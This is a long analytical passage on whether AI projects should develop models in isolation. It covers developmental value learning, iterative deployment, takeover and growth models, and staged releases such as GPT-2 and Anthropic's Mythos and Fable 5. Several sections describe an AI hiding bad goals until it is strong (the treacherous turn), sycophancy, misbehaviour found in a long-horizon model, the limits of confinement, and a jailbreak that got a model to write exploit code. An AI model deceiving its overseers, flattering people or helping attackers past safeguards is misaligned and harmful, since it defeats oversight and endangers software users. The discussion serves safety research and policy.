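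The theory gives a reason to expect that isolation would make an AI's values different, but much less reason to expect that it would make them worse, because interaction can have stable results that are bad. Weinbaum and Veitas mention that a cancerous cell can be as stable as a healthy one. An AI that formed its values among fraudsters and advertisers might be better coordinated with society than one developed in a laboratory, and also more harmful. The conclusion that isolation makes AI less safe requires a further assumption, that an AI would learn better values from society at large than from its developers. This may be true, but it doesn't follow from the theory.

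The theory also conflicts somewhat with the earlier proposals. Goertzel and Pitt had recommended stable goals arranged in a hierarchy. By 2015 Goertzel saw explicit goals as temporary support for an AI's early stages, and expected a superintelligent AI to leave them behind as it modified itself. But if an AI's values stay open to change, later experience could undo a good upbringing. Goertzel acknowledged that his approach came with no guarantees.

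### Who controls the teachers

Goertzel also objected to closed projects on political grounds. He used the phrase "Friendly AI vanguardism" for the belief that only a small group of exceptionally rational people can be trusted to build a safe superintelligence. He saw this belief in Bostrom's closed international project, and he thought an open project would do better because it could draw on the whole world's technical and moral insight.

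He and Pitt had given practical reasons for this in 2012. Outside experts cannot find flaws in a design they are not allowed to see, and programmers know from experience that closed code rarely gets as much criticism as public code. Secrecy also doesn't reliably keep AI away from bad people, because someone could corrupt the developers' leaders or seize the work by force, and a member of the group could defect for money or power.

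Open code is also dangerous, because anyone can copy it for a bad purpose. Goertzel and Pitt concluded that neither approach was a cure-all. They observed that terrorists had made little use of dangerous knowledge that was already public, apparently because people who join terrorist groups are rarely good at turning research into working systems. This was reassuring in 2012, but it is less so if AI can supply the missing skill. By 2025, several companies could no longer rule that out.

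Hruy Tsegaye, an Ethiopian writer and developer of educational technology, told Goertzel that restricting AGI to a chosen few would be "the highway to tyranny". He argued that people with guns and money would control this group, and that AGI might then destroy most of humanity on their behalf. Making AI obey its owners perfectly would not remove this danger, because a tyrant would want an obedient AI.

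Selling the AI to the public would not remove Tsegaye's worry either. People who pay for ChatGPT can switch to a competitor, but they do not choose who runs OpenAI. The worry is a reason to make AI developers answerable to the public, whether or not they have customers. Bostrom's closed project was supposed to achieve something like this by giving all of humanity a say in its aims. Goertzel, who had lived in the Washington area for nine years and worked with several government agencies, found it very hard to imagine a group of such agencies running the project as Bostrom described.

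### Learning from use

The engineering argument does not depend on a theory of how minds develop. In early 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* defended the company's version of it, iterative deployment.

OpenAI wrote that it used to expect AGI to arrive in a sudden jump. In that case, today's systems would be useful mainly for practice, and developers should treat them with more caution than their abilities seem to warrant, as OpenAI did when it initially withheld its language model GPT-2. OpenAI had since come to see the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If each system is a modest step beyond the last, developers can learn how to make the next one safe by studying the one already in use.

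Real use can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for. If those faults first appear in weaker systems, they do less damage, and developers can correct them before a stronger system has the same problem. Gradual deployment also gives the public and institutions time to adapt. OpenAI concluded that, in a world of continuous progress, deployment "aids rather than opposes safety". It did not assume that good behaviour would carry over automatically to later models, and described lessons from earlier ones as useful but not definitive.

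OpenAI later had an experience that fits the first part of this argument well. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work on its own for very long periods. Limited use of the model revealed kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests had missed. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures, improved the model and its monitoring, and then restored limited access.

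This is good evidence that tests can't replace use, but weaker evidence that developers need customers, because all of the use was inside OpenAI. A company like SSI could give a model real work, watch it closely and learn the same lessons without selling anything.

Outside users add numbers and variety. Suppose a fault appears at random with probability q each time someone uses a system. The chance of seeing it at least once in n uses is

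1 − (1 − q)^n

If a fault appears once in a million uses, a laboratory that runs the system 1,000 times has about a 0.1% chance of seeing it. If the public uses the system ten million times, someone will almost certainly encounter the fault. But that person has to recognise it and tell the developer, and if the fault is serious enough, a single encounter may already cause the harm.

OpenAI accepts that releasing a model can become too dangerous. It wrote that if a model's risks outweighed its benefits, it would probably test the model in secure settings while it looked for a solution. It might give access only to trusted people, or release the model's outputs but keep the model private. These are forms of isolation, so part of the disagreement between OpenAI and its critics is about when isolation should begin.

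Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, criticised the company's statement for subtly favouring the release of models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger, according to Fortune (2025). But OpenAI had also written that the best time to act is before a risk fully materialises, which would support withholding a model on weaker evidence. The criteria for release are in a separate document, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, so these general remarks don't establish how much evidence would stop a release.

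### A system that waits

Bostrom's treacherous turn, in which an AI hides bad goals until it is strong, is a problem for both arguments. Such an AI would seem well behaved to both its developers and its customers. Good behaviour is evidence of good goals only if an AI with bad goals would be likely to behave differently. The calculation about rare faults doesn't help here, because it assumes that faults appear at random, and a scheming AI would choose when to misbehave.

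Goertzel replied that Bostrom had shown a treacherous turn to be possible but had given no reason to think it especially likely. He suggested studying AIs below the human level to find the conditions in which they turn on people, and to test whether a closer relationship with their makers makes this less common. The developmental argument needs such an experiment, because without one nobody knows whether upbringing affects the danger at all. But researchers could do the experiment in a closed laboratory. And a system below the human level might be too weak to plan a convincing deception, in which case its honesty would be weak evidence about how its successors would behave.

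Defenders of iterative deployment answer, more practically, that developers don't have to rely on a clean record. OpenAI proposes several layers of protection, including monitoring after release, so that one failed safeguard does not lead to disaster. Its experience in 2026 also counts against the most pessimistic version of Bostrom's argument, because some worrying behaviour appeared early, in a form that people could see and stop. That makes it less likely that every dangerous tendency will stay hidden until the end, though it can't show how many were hidden.

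A deceptive system could fool a closed laboratory too, so isolation would help only by limiting what the system could reach when it stopped pretending.

### Understanding values and adopting them

Even an AI that hides nothing might learn a great deal about human values without coming to share them. A con artist understands what his victims care about and uses it against them. Bostrom (2012) supports this worry more generally in *The Superintelligent Will* with his orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent's intelligence puts hardly any limit on what its ultimate goals could be. If so, years of contact with people might make an AI an expert on human values without changing its own goals.

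In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser, who then led the institute Yudkowsky had co-founded, pressed this point on Goertzel. He argued that what humans want is complex and fragile, and that we are still confused about it ourselves, so a superhuman AGI would almost certainly optimise the world for something else.

Goertzel answered in his 2015 review that the orthogonality thesis concerns which minds are possible in principle. He argued that developers will design and teach an AGI rather than pick one at random from all possible minds, and that its later versions will grow from that starting point. Weinbaum went further and told him that ability and goals develop together and cannot seriously be separated.

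Goertzel later stated the optimistic view more precisely in *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems*. His Value Learning Thesis is that an AGI will probably adopt human values genuinely if people teach it interactively, through experience, while its intelligence rises towards the human level. A companion thesis is that if an AGI that starts with human-like values keeps modifying itself, its values should end up roughly the same as those of humans who kept making themselves more intelligent. Even if this is right, people today might not like those values.

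The Value Learning Thesis is a clear statement of what the developmental argument requires, but it is still a conjecture. Even if an AI's mind is not random, training can push it in a bad direction. For example, Goertzel and Pitt planned to give OpenCog an initial desire for its teacher's approval. Such a system might come to care about what its teacher approves of, as many children do. It might also learn to say whatever the teacher likes to hear, which in today's chatbots is called sycophancy. Goertzel admitted that an AI that absorbed values from its interactions with people could learn the wrong lessons or take a treacherous turn.

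Goertzel's narrower warning, against giving a powerful system a short, explicit goal, is stronger. He drew it from stories such as Bostrom's, in which an AI told to make people smile paralyses their facial muscles into permanent grins. Contact with people could plausibly correct that sort of mistake, because they can object that they meant something else. It would help much less if the system could already work out what they meant but its goals didn't include doing it.

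Developers can also teach an AI while confining it. Sotala and Yampolskiy favoured confinement for the medium term and considered value learning one of the most promising approaches for the long term. A developer could keep an AI off the internet and bring in a varied group of people to teach it, which would provide some of the two-way contact recommended in the developmental argument, though on a much smaller scale than a public release.

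### When failures stop being small

Trial and error works when people survive the errors and can undo them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, which speaks only for its individual author. It criticizes OpenAI on this point and argues that continuous progress need not be slow. OpenAI's statement had predicted that the world after AGI would probably differ more from today's than today's does from that of the 1500s, and that the transformation would start within a few years. Progress could be continuous and still be too fast for anyone to learn from one system before the next arrived.

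The MIRI author also argued that uncertainty is no reason to press on. Scientists can reason from what they already know, and they have no duty to run an experiment that might kill everyone. Human history offers some evidence, since many species of large animals died out around the time that humans, a more intelligent species, reached their region. On this view, a company that thinks its product could cause human extinction has to show that it won't.

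The MIRI author wanted companies to stop racing to build superintelligence, so this objection applies to closed projects as much as to OpenAI. The author also quoted a 2015 blog post in which Sam Altman doubted that measures such as disconnecting computers from networks would stop anything but accidental errors. If Altman was right, the secure settings that OpenAI keeps in reserve might fail when it most needs them.

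Goertzel, in *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong* (2025), agreed that nobody can be certain AGI won't lead to extinction, but he thought that concluding "everybody dies" from this uncertainty showed a failure of imagination. This is a fair reply to someone who is sure of disaster, but it does not answer the MIRI author, whose argument requires only a decent chance of disaster.

Goertzel's own work with Pitt contains a better reply, but it depends on timing. They hoped that a community of AGIs with similar ethics could correct a member that went wrong. They conceded that this would not work in a "hard takeoff", in which one AGI rapidly becomes far more powerful than the rest. They proposed keeping early self-improvement slow and starting serious work on AGI soon, while weaker computers would limit its progress and ethical theory could keep up. That was reasonable advice in 2012, but most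 of the slow period they wanted to use has passed.

OpenAI tries to keep failures small by controlling access. In the 2026 case, few people had access to the model, the company monitored it, and staff could pause it when something went wrong. OpenAI also reported that improving the model's results on tests based on real incidents led to safer behaviour when people used it again. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought this sort of iteration could work if it led developers to the underlying problem, but warned that they were "sitting on a time bomb" if they only patched each new symptom. It would be a good sign if the next, more capable model avoided related failures that nobody had specifically trained it to avoid.

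The two arguments against isolation conflict over a developer's power to withdraw a model. OpenAI could withdraw its model because it controlled every copy. Goertzel and Pitt wanted the world to be able to inspect and copy an AGI's code, but once people have their own copies, no developer can recall them all. Iterative deployment therefore requires developers to keep at least the model's weights isolated for as long as they may need to undo a release.

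## The case that isolated projects fall behind

A developer that keeps its model's weights private loses little, because it can still buy chips, hire researchers and read other people's papers. The economic argument against isolation is that a project loses more with each further connection it gives up. Outsiders make most of what a project uses and come up with most of the useful ideas in its field. A group that keeps exchanging goods and ideas with outsiders should grow faster than one that stops, even if the one that stops began ahead.

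### The wealth of strangers

Hanson (1999), in *Dreams of Autarky*, argued that his fellow futurists expected too much autarky, or self-sufficiency. They imagined space colonies that needed almost nothing from Earth, and refrigerator-sized factories that could make any product, including more factories. Some imagined a computer program that would improve itself until it could outthink everyone. Hanson suspected that these ideas appeal to people because human minds evolved in small tribes that made nearly everything they used.

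People have since grown rich by specialising and trading. A factory assembles parts from distant factories, which use materials from more distant mines, and the savings from specialisation far exceed the cost of transport. Specialists who work near one another also get better at their specialty faster. Growth in one place therefore depends on growth elsewhere. For example, computer chips keep getting harder to shrink, but a richer world can afford to spend more on the problem. Hanson added that when regions were cut off from one another, the smaller ones grew more slowly, though he gave no figures.

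Hanson allowed that small isolated groups were becoming more capable, but connected groups were improving too and remained far ahead. One group could take over the world by improving its own technology only if progress in that technology depended solely on advances the group could keep making by itself, and if those advances were enough to dominate everything else. He wrote that the world had not yet seen such a technology.

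This argument concerns what a project takes in, so it is weaker against a company like SSI than it first appears. A country that exported nothing would soon be unable to pay for imports, but a laboratory that sells nothing can keep buying what it needs for as long as its investors will pay.

### A company that kept its tools to itself

Hanson returned to the subject in late 2008, in a long exchange of blog posts with Eliezer Yudkowsky about whether one AI could improve itself fast enough to overtake the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) republished the posts as a book. "Foom" is their word for such a sudden takeoff.

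Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which owns a set of tools useful for improving one another. It might sell a few minor patents, but it keeps its main improvements private and uses them to make better tools, until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. This plan is close to a straight shot, with tools in place of superintelligence. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that it had even a tiny chance of working.

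The nearest real example Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the first mouse they had ever seen, along with video conferencing and hypertext. Engelbart had understood the power of computers earlier than almost anyone, yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that a good tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

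Engelbart's case shows that a talented team with self-improving tools won't necessarily pull far ahead of everyone else. It is weaker evidence that isolation holds a team back, because Engelbart wasn't isolated. He demonstrated his inventions in public, and other people adopted them.

In a later post, "Shared AI Wins", Hanson argued that new technologies begin with many designs and then converge on a few. Once most developers use the same standards, each can adopt the others' improvements, and developers who start from scratch on their own rarely beat them. He distinguished an AI's architecture, its few most important design choices, from its content, the many smaller things it has learned. If AIs get better mainly by accumulating content, and developers with customers share that content, the whole industry might grow very quickly, but it is hard to see how one project would get far ahead.

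An isolated project would do better if AI progress depended more on a few deep insights into architecture. Hanson considered a series of twenty such insights, each doubling a system's effectiveness and so helping its makers find the next. Together they would multiply its effectiveness by about a million. He thought even that would be nowhere near enough to take over the world, and he saw no evidence that such a series existed.

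Secrecy may also keep a project's rivals from catching up. Hanson listed what determines how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others, and one factor was how much they can find out about each other's work, because leaks let the others copy the leader. He believed this was the main reason farming and industry spread more evenly than earlier transitions, such as the one that gave humans their dominance over other animals. If so, a project that is already ahead might gain more by stopping rivals from copying it than it loses by being cut off from some useful knowledge.

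The engineer Eric Drexler's 2019 account of AI progress supports Hanson's view. He pictured advanced AI as a large collection of services, each doing a particular task, such as translating text or designing a circuit. Some services would help develop new ones, so AI would speed up its own development through the work of many research teams across an economy, without needing a single machine that rewrote itself. By the time somebody could build a powerful self-modifying agent, the world's AI services would already have comparable abilities, so the agent would have much less of an advantage. In such a world, an isolated project would have to recreate a whole industry's services or do without them.

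### Growth from the inside

Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart could never have taken over the world, and used arithmetic to explain why. If a group creates only 1% of the progress it uses, a tool that makes its own people 50% more productive speeds up its progress by only 0.5%, because the rest still arrives from outside at the usual pace. In general, if a group produces a share h of the progress it uses and a private tool raises its productivity by a fraction g, its total progress rises by h × g. Most companies with trade secrets are in this position, with a small private advantage on top of the progress they get from outside.

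The calculation changes if h is large. A software team in 1970 could not use its better software to make electricity cheaper, so it could not reduce most of its costs. An AI that could do AI research would supply the most important input itself. If h were 80%, the same 50% improvement would raise total progress by 40%, and the project could use that extra progress to make the next improvement. Yudkowsky called such systems "self-swallowing" because they absorb their own supply chains, and he expected races between them to be much less stable.

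His best-known example was the human brain. In one of the posts, an imaginary sceptic who has never seen a civilisation doubts that early humans will leave chimpanzees behind. The sceptic cites David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, which says that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is worse at everything, and concludes that humans and chimpanzees should trade and both advance. But comparative advantage is a reason to trade only if the gains outweigh the effort of trading, and the believer replies that nothing a chimpanzee could offer would be worth the effort of explaining an idea to it.

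Hanson replied that early humans got ahead because genes hardly ever cross from one species to another, so chimpanzees could not copy a better brain. People can copy each other's inventions, so an inventor's lead has usually been much smaller. Yudkowsky accepted much the same mechanism in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He wrote that humans would not have pulled far ahead of other primates if their improvements had been spreading to those primates. He also argued that the most advanced country does not pull ever further ahead because knowledge crosses borders. China's economy was growing by about 8% a year and Australia's by about 3%, because China could cheaply import knowledge others had already produced.

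The example of the human brain shows that a group can win without trading with its rivals, provided its advantages don't leak to them. But humans constantly exchanged ideas with one another, so the example doesn't show that a lone thinker can win. An isolated AI project would need some substitute for that exchange. Many copies of one model working together might provide it, although they may share the same blind spots.

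Yudkowsky also doubted that large groups combine their thinking well. His example was a 1999 online game in which the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, played a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on the moves. The team played far better than its best individual members could have, so sharing helped, but Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves. Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's discussion forums during the game, and admitted that this made the example much weaker. Kasparov kept his own thoughts private while reading everyone else's, which may also be the best position for a secretive laboratory.

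### How the forecasts have held up

Yudkowsky expected an AI's improvements to stay within that AI, partly because AI programs had little in common. Two programs that saw the same apple might each form a concept of it that the other couldn't read. Relearning everything from raw data would usually be easier for a program than importing what another had learned.

This now looks like the weaker part of Yudkowsky's argument. Developers have largely converged on the transformer, as Hanson's account of standards would predict, and they can pass skills between models by distillation, using ordinary text, without the models having to read each other's internal concepts. By 2013 Yudkowsky had already moved partly towards Hanson's view, noting that the sharing of algorithms through open-source chess programs had sped up progress in computer chess. He still leaned towards a single AI pulling ahead,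 mainly because he expected improvements in intelligence to bring such large gains that other factors would hardly matter.

Hanson made an equally important mistake in underestimating general learning methods. In 2008 he called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right architecture. He admired Cyc, whose staff entered common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. In a later discussion, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM whose predictions were better*, one commenter recalled Hanson's view as implying that deep learning, the method behind current models, could not possibly work. General methods have since achieved a great deal with large amounts of data and computing power. In 1999 Hanson had also expected software to become collectively much smarter than people long before a single program could pass for a person in conversation, but one model can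 now converse, write software and prove theorems.

But Hanson had also told Yudkowsky that an AI would need to inherit large parts of humanity's accumulated content. An AI can get that content through pretraining, even in a closed laboratory. Hanson was right that an AI needs knowledge from outsiders, but this slows an isolated project only if isolation keeps the project from getting that knowledge.

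### Could a leader outgrow everyone else?

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, revived the dispute at the scale of nations. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) begins with ordinary exponential growth. If two economies both grow at 3% a year, the larger one stays larger by the same ratio forever. After AGI, however, a country could spend its output on more AI systems and robots, which would produce more output. The growth rate itself would then rise. Forethought illustrates this with the equation

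Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is an economy's initial output and k is a constant. Here an economy's growth rate at any moment is k times its current output, so a country twice as large as another grows twice as fast, and its lead keeps widening.

Forethought then considers trade, which largely restores Hanson's conclusion. The outcome depends on the size of the group that trades together. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if it cut itself off while the rest of the world kept trading, the rest would outgrow it. A country or alliance would need more than half of world output to refuse trade and still win. Forethought thinks that a lead in AI could plausibly take the United States past that mark, and that the United States and its allies together are already past it.

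Even then, cutting off trade would hurt, because no country makes everything it needs. The Dutch company ASML makes essential chipmaking machines that nobody else could quickly replace. Forethought imagines that a sudden break might temporarily cut everyone's output to a third. A country might accept that if its economy were doubling every few weeks or months, or it might threaten a break to get better terms.

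The objection Forethought takes most seriously is that the leader has to discover new technology, while everyone else can study and copy the result. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1, it published a graph showing that the model performed better when it used more computing power to answer. According to Forethought, even this graph made similar systems much easier to reproduce. Physical products are even harder to protect, because a buyer can take a robot apart. A government could ban such sales, but its own companies would lose revenue and want to keep selling. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the world only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

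A single company would find it easier to keep its staff and products under control but much harder to get big enough. Forethought supposes that a company with a monopoly on the best AI acquires $1 trillion of physical capital, such as factories and machines, against about $400 trillion in the rest of the world. Nine doublings would take it to $512 trillion. If rivals needed nine months to catch up in AI, the company's capital would have to double every month. Forethought expected capital to double in about a year just after AGI, though it later added that faster doubling was more plausible if a burst of software progress came first. It considers the scenario unlikely but surprisingly plausible.

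The company in this story is hardly isolated, since it withholds its best technology but trades in almost everything else. It has to buy an enormous amount of equipment and raw material, and it would probably pay for them by selling things. A laboratory that only avoided customers could be just as secretive, but it wouldn't have the company's factories.

#### Do leaks speed up too?

Readers debated copying in the comments on the LessWrong version of the essay, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*. One commenter pointed out that people leak, spy and reverse-engineer products at a human pace. If rivals take six months to copy an invention, they are six months behind a leader moving at normal speed, but 50 years of normal progress behind one moving 100 times as fast. Yudkowsky made a similar point in 2008 about digital researchers who think 10,000 times as fast as people, for whom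 a 50-minute head start amounts to almost a year.

Tom Davidson, who wrote the essay, replied that AI should speed up copying as well. An engineer with a finished product to study has more clues than one starting from nothing, so he saw no obvious reason for copying to lag if AI makes invention 100 times faster. The commenter had assumed that humans would do the copying, while Davidson had assumed that the copyists would have AI of their own. The commenter then agreed that copying might speed up almost as much as invention if the followers had equally good AI, but doubted that they would get it in time.

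Leaks therefore matter more the faster the leader is moving. Rivals who are three months behind today could end up too far behind to catch up if progress became much faster, unless that progress also helped them copy faster.

### When the rival draws level

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on these assumptions. Suppose an isolated project starts with L times the capability of an integrated rival. The isolated project grows at a continuous rate a, and the rival grows at a higher rate b because it learns from customers and partners. If the rival starts at 1, then after t years the isolated project is at L × e^(at) and the rival is at e^(bt). The rival draws level after

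t = ln(L) / (b − a)

years. Let L be 2, a be 0.6 and b be 1.0. The isolated project then multiplies its capability by about 1.8 each year and the rival by about 2.7, and the rival draws level after about 1.7 years. A bigger head start helps surprisingly little. Starting with four times the rival's capability, rather than twice, buys the isolated project only another 1.7 years.

The isolated project could read its rival's published work but publish nothing itself, which economists would call a one-way spillover. If reading recovers a share s of the growth the project lost by isolating itself, the time the rival needs to catch up becomes ln(L) / [(1 − s)(b − a)]. The rival needs about 3.5 years if reading recovers half the loss and about 17 years if it recovers 90%. If reading recovers everything, the rival never catches up. However, the rival could stop publishing if it noticed this.

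A project may not learn much from a rival it is ahead of. Suppose instead that reading helps only after the isolated project has fallen behind, and that reading then closes the gap at a rate c. The rival still draws level after 1.7 years, but the isolated project's capability eventually settles at a fraction c / (c + b − a) of the rival's. If c is 1.2, that fraction is three quarters, which leaves the isolated project permanently about three and a half months behind. It has lost the race but might still be close enough to matter.

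The second change lets the isolated project's growth rate rise in proportion to its capability, as in Forethought's equation. The project still starts with a capability of 2 and a growth rate of 0.6, so its capability after t years is 2 / (1 − 0.6t). The rival keeps its constant growth rate of 1.0. The lead shrinks from 2 to about 1.7 over the first eight months and then widens, so the rival never catches up. The equation gives infinite capability after 20 months, which no real project could reach, so something would have to slow the growth before then.

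This result seems to support Yudkowsky only if the rival lacks the same ability. If the rival's growth also rises in proportion to its capability, starting from its higher rate of 1.0, it catches up with the isolated project in less than nine months, which is sooner than it would without self-improvement.

| Assumption (all numbers illustrative) | What happens to the isolated project's lead |
|---|---|
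| Both grow at constant rates, 0.6 and 1.0 | Gone after 1.7 years |
| Reading recovers half of the lost growth | Gone after 3.5 years |
| Reading recovers all of the lost growth | Never disappears |
| Reading helps only after falling behind | Gone after 1.7 years, then the project stays close behind |
| Only the isolated project's growth speeds up | Shrinks for eight months, then widens |
| Both projects' growth speeds up | Gone in under nine months |

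The result depends mostly on whether the rival grows faster and whether the isolated project has a source of growth that the rival lacks. Self-improvement could offset the rival's advantage if only the isolated project had it, or if it made outside contributions so unimportant that a and b were nearly equal. In the second case, the project with the head start would keep it. Forethought's simplest model assumes the second case, since every country follows the same equation and gains nothing from the others.

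### Two quantities to measure

Real evidence could replace some of these invented numbers. One quantity to measure is the share of a developer's progress that it would lose by isolating itself. In the example this share is (b − a) / b, or 40%. If it were only 10%, the rival would need almost seven years to catch up, and much else could change in that time. The share includes progress that depends on sales revenue and lessons from customers, unless the developer can replace them with investment and with AI that does research in-house. It excludes progress that depends on chips bought with investors' money or papers that anyone can read.

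The other quantity is how fast ideas leak compared with how fast the leader is moving. A useful measure would be the time between one developer's discovery and a rival's use of it, together with how much further the discoverer has advanced by then. It would need to cover leaks both into and out of an isolated project, since the project gains by learning about others and loses its lead when they learn about it.

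## Partial isolation: limited release and closed test economies

The speed at which rivals catch up matters even to developers who treat isolation as temporary and a matter of degree. A developer can begin with a limited release, giving a new model only to selected users or publishing it in stages, and widen access as evidence accumulates that it is safe. With this cautious form of iterative deployment, a fault that appears early harms fewer people.

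For a limited release to work, the first users have to discover things that are relevant to the next, larger group, and someone has to use the delay to prepare. OpenAI tried limited release in 2019, and by 2026 the US government was asking for it.

### GPT-2, released in four steps

When OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write realistic paragraphs, in February 2019, it published only the smallest of four versions. That version had 124 million weights, and the largest had 1.5 billion. OpenAI also held back the code and training data because it feared that people would use the model to produce fake news, according to Synced (2019). OpenAI's report on the episode, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, explained that staggering the versions left time to study the risks, as VentureBeat reported. OpenAI could use what it learned from a small model to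 decide what to do with a larger one.

The second version followed in May, the third in August and the last on 5 November. OpenAI used these nine months for research with outside partners. In a Cornell University survey, people rated the credibility of text from the three larger versions at 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10. The small difference between the last two scores made OpenAI more willing to release the largest version. A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised GPT-2's text about 95% of the time, but considered it too unreliable to use alone. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

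The restriction was already becoming less effective. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and by November other developers had published larger models. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway, to give the field a complete example of a staged release. Its policy director, Jack Clark, told MIT Technology Review that AI researchers would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes work, and that OpenAI was creating one. Oren Etzioni, whose Allen Institute for AI had staged the release of its own model, praised the intention but questioned whether the fanfare was warranted. OpenAI later attributed its caution to its earlier expectation that AGI would arrive in a sudden jump.

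### Mythos Preview goes to the defenders

In April 2026, Anthropic was concerned about a more concrete danger. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software vulnerabilities (flaws that let an attacker break into a system or crash it) better than all but the most skilled people. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model found a vulnerability that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years, and another in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem.

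Anthropic did not offer the model to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised them up to $100 million of free use. These organisations were supposed to find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar model.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) reports that the company added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to the project, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. The company expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

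The head start was shorter than that. In April OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, it was similar to Mythos, if slightly worse, at carrying out a cyberattack. OpenAI relied on safeguards to block dangerous uses. If those held, the defenders kept some of their advantage, but Anthropic could not decide alone how long the public would wait for such a model.

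### More flaws found than fixed

Outsiders can see little of what Glasswing's partners repaired in their own software. The best public success is Mozilla's Firefox browser. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in one version, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model, according to Techzine. More than 100 developers worked on this for about two months.

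Anthropic also searched open-source software for flaws, and it publishes a running count of how many it has reported and how many have been fixed. By 22 May it had reported 1,596 to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 97, according to figures that Openwall (2026) copied from the dashboard at the time. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087, of which maintainers had fixed 629. The share fixed doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number reported and not known to be fixed rose from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers fixed about three. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported no more.

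Many more findings had not reached maintainers. Claude models had produced 37,966 candidate findings by November, and outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376. The firms judged 94% of those to be real. Anthropic says this human review is the step that limits the process.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a lower count of 217 fixes, only 15 of them new since early September, when nearly 12,000 new candidates arrived. According to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), the counts differ because Anthropic's detailed ledger marks 217 flaws as fixed, while its total of 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a repair, whether or not they answered the report. KIberblick also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data. Even on Anthropic's figures, most reported flaws remain open.

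The remaining danger is harder to estimate. VulnCheck tracked 442 officially catalogued vulnerabilities that it could credit to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two. Some vulnerability reports are wrong or trivial. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, rated six as low severity, and had yet to assess the other nine.

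Accurate reports can be just as hard to cope with. In *Myths in R2Land*, the programmer known as pancake (2026) described asking Anthropic's scanning service to check radare2, a tool for analysing software. Two weeks later, 372 reports arrived at once, and pancake could not find a false one. Pancake maintains more than a million lines of code alone, as a hobby, and has a policy of fixing and disclosing known vulnerabilities within 24 hours.

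Keeping the model from attackers gave both Mozilla and radare2 a head start, but only Mozilla had enough staff to use it well, with a hundred developers compared with radare2's one.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look dangerous. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. This restricted one dangerous ability and left the rest of the model open to the public. A week earlier Anthropic had written that, as far as it knew, no developer yet had safeguards good enough to release Mythos-level abilities generally.

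The government soon had doubts too, and on 12 June it used export controls, which normally keep sensitive goods and technology from going abroad, to bar foreign nationals from both versions. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known American use of export controls of this kind. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both versions for everyone, including American organisations that were using Mythos 5 for defence.

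The dispute concerned a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had used one to get Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter did not give specific details of its concern. The company complied with the directive, but argued that if the government treated every narrow jailbreak this way, no developer could release a new model. It wanted the government to have the power to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law.

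Fortune (2026) reported that officials told Anthropic they would lift the restrictions once it had addressed their security concerns. Officials let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and removed the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 became available again the next day.

The suspension probably did little to keep dangerous knowledge from attackers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that every other model the company tested could reproduce the exploit, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in finding this, but it named the models, so others could check the result.

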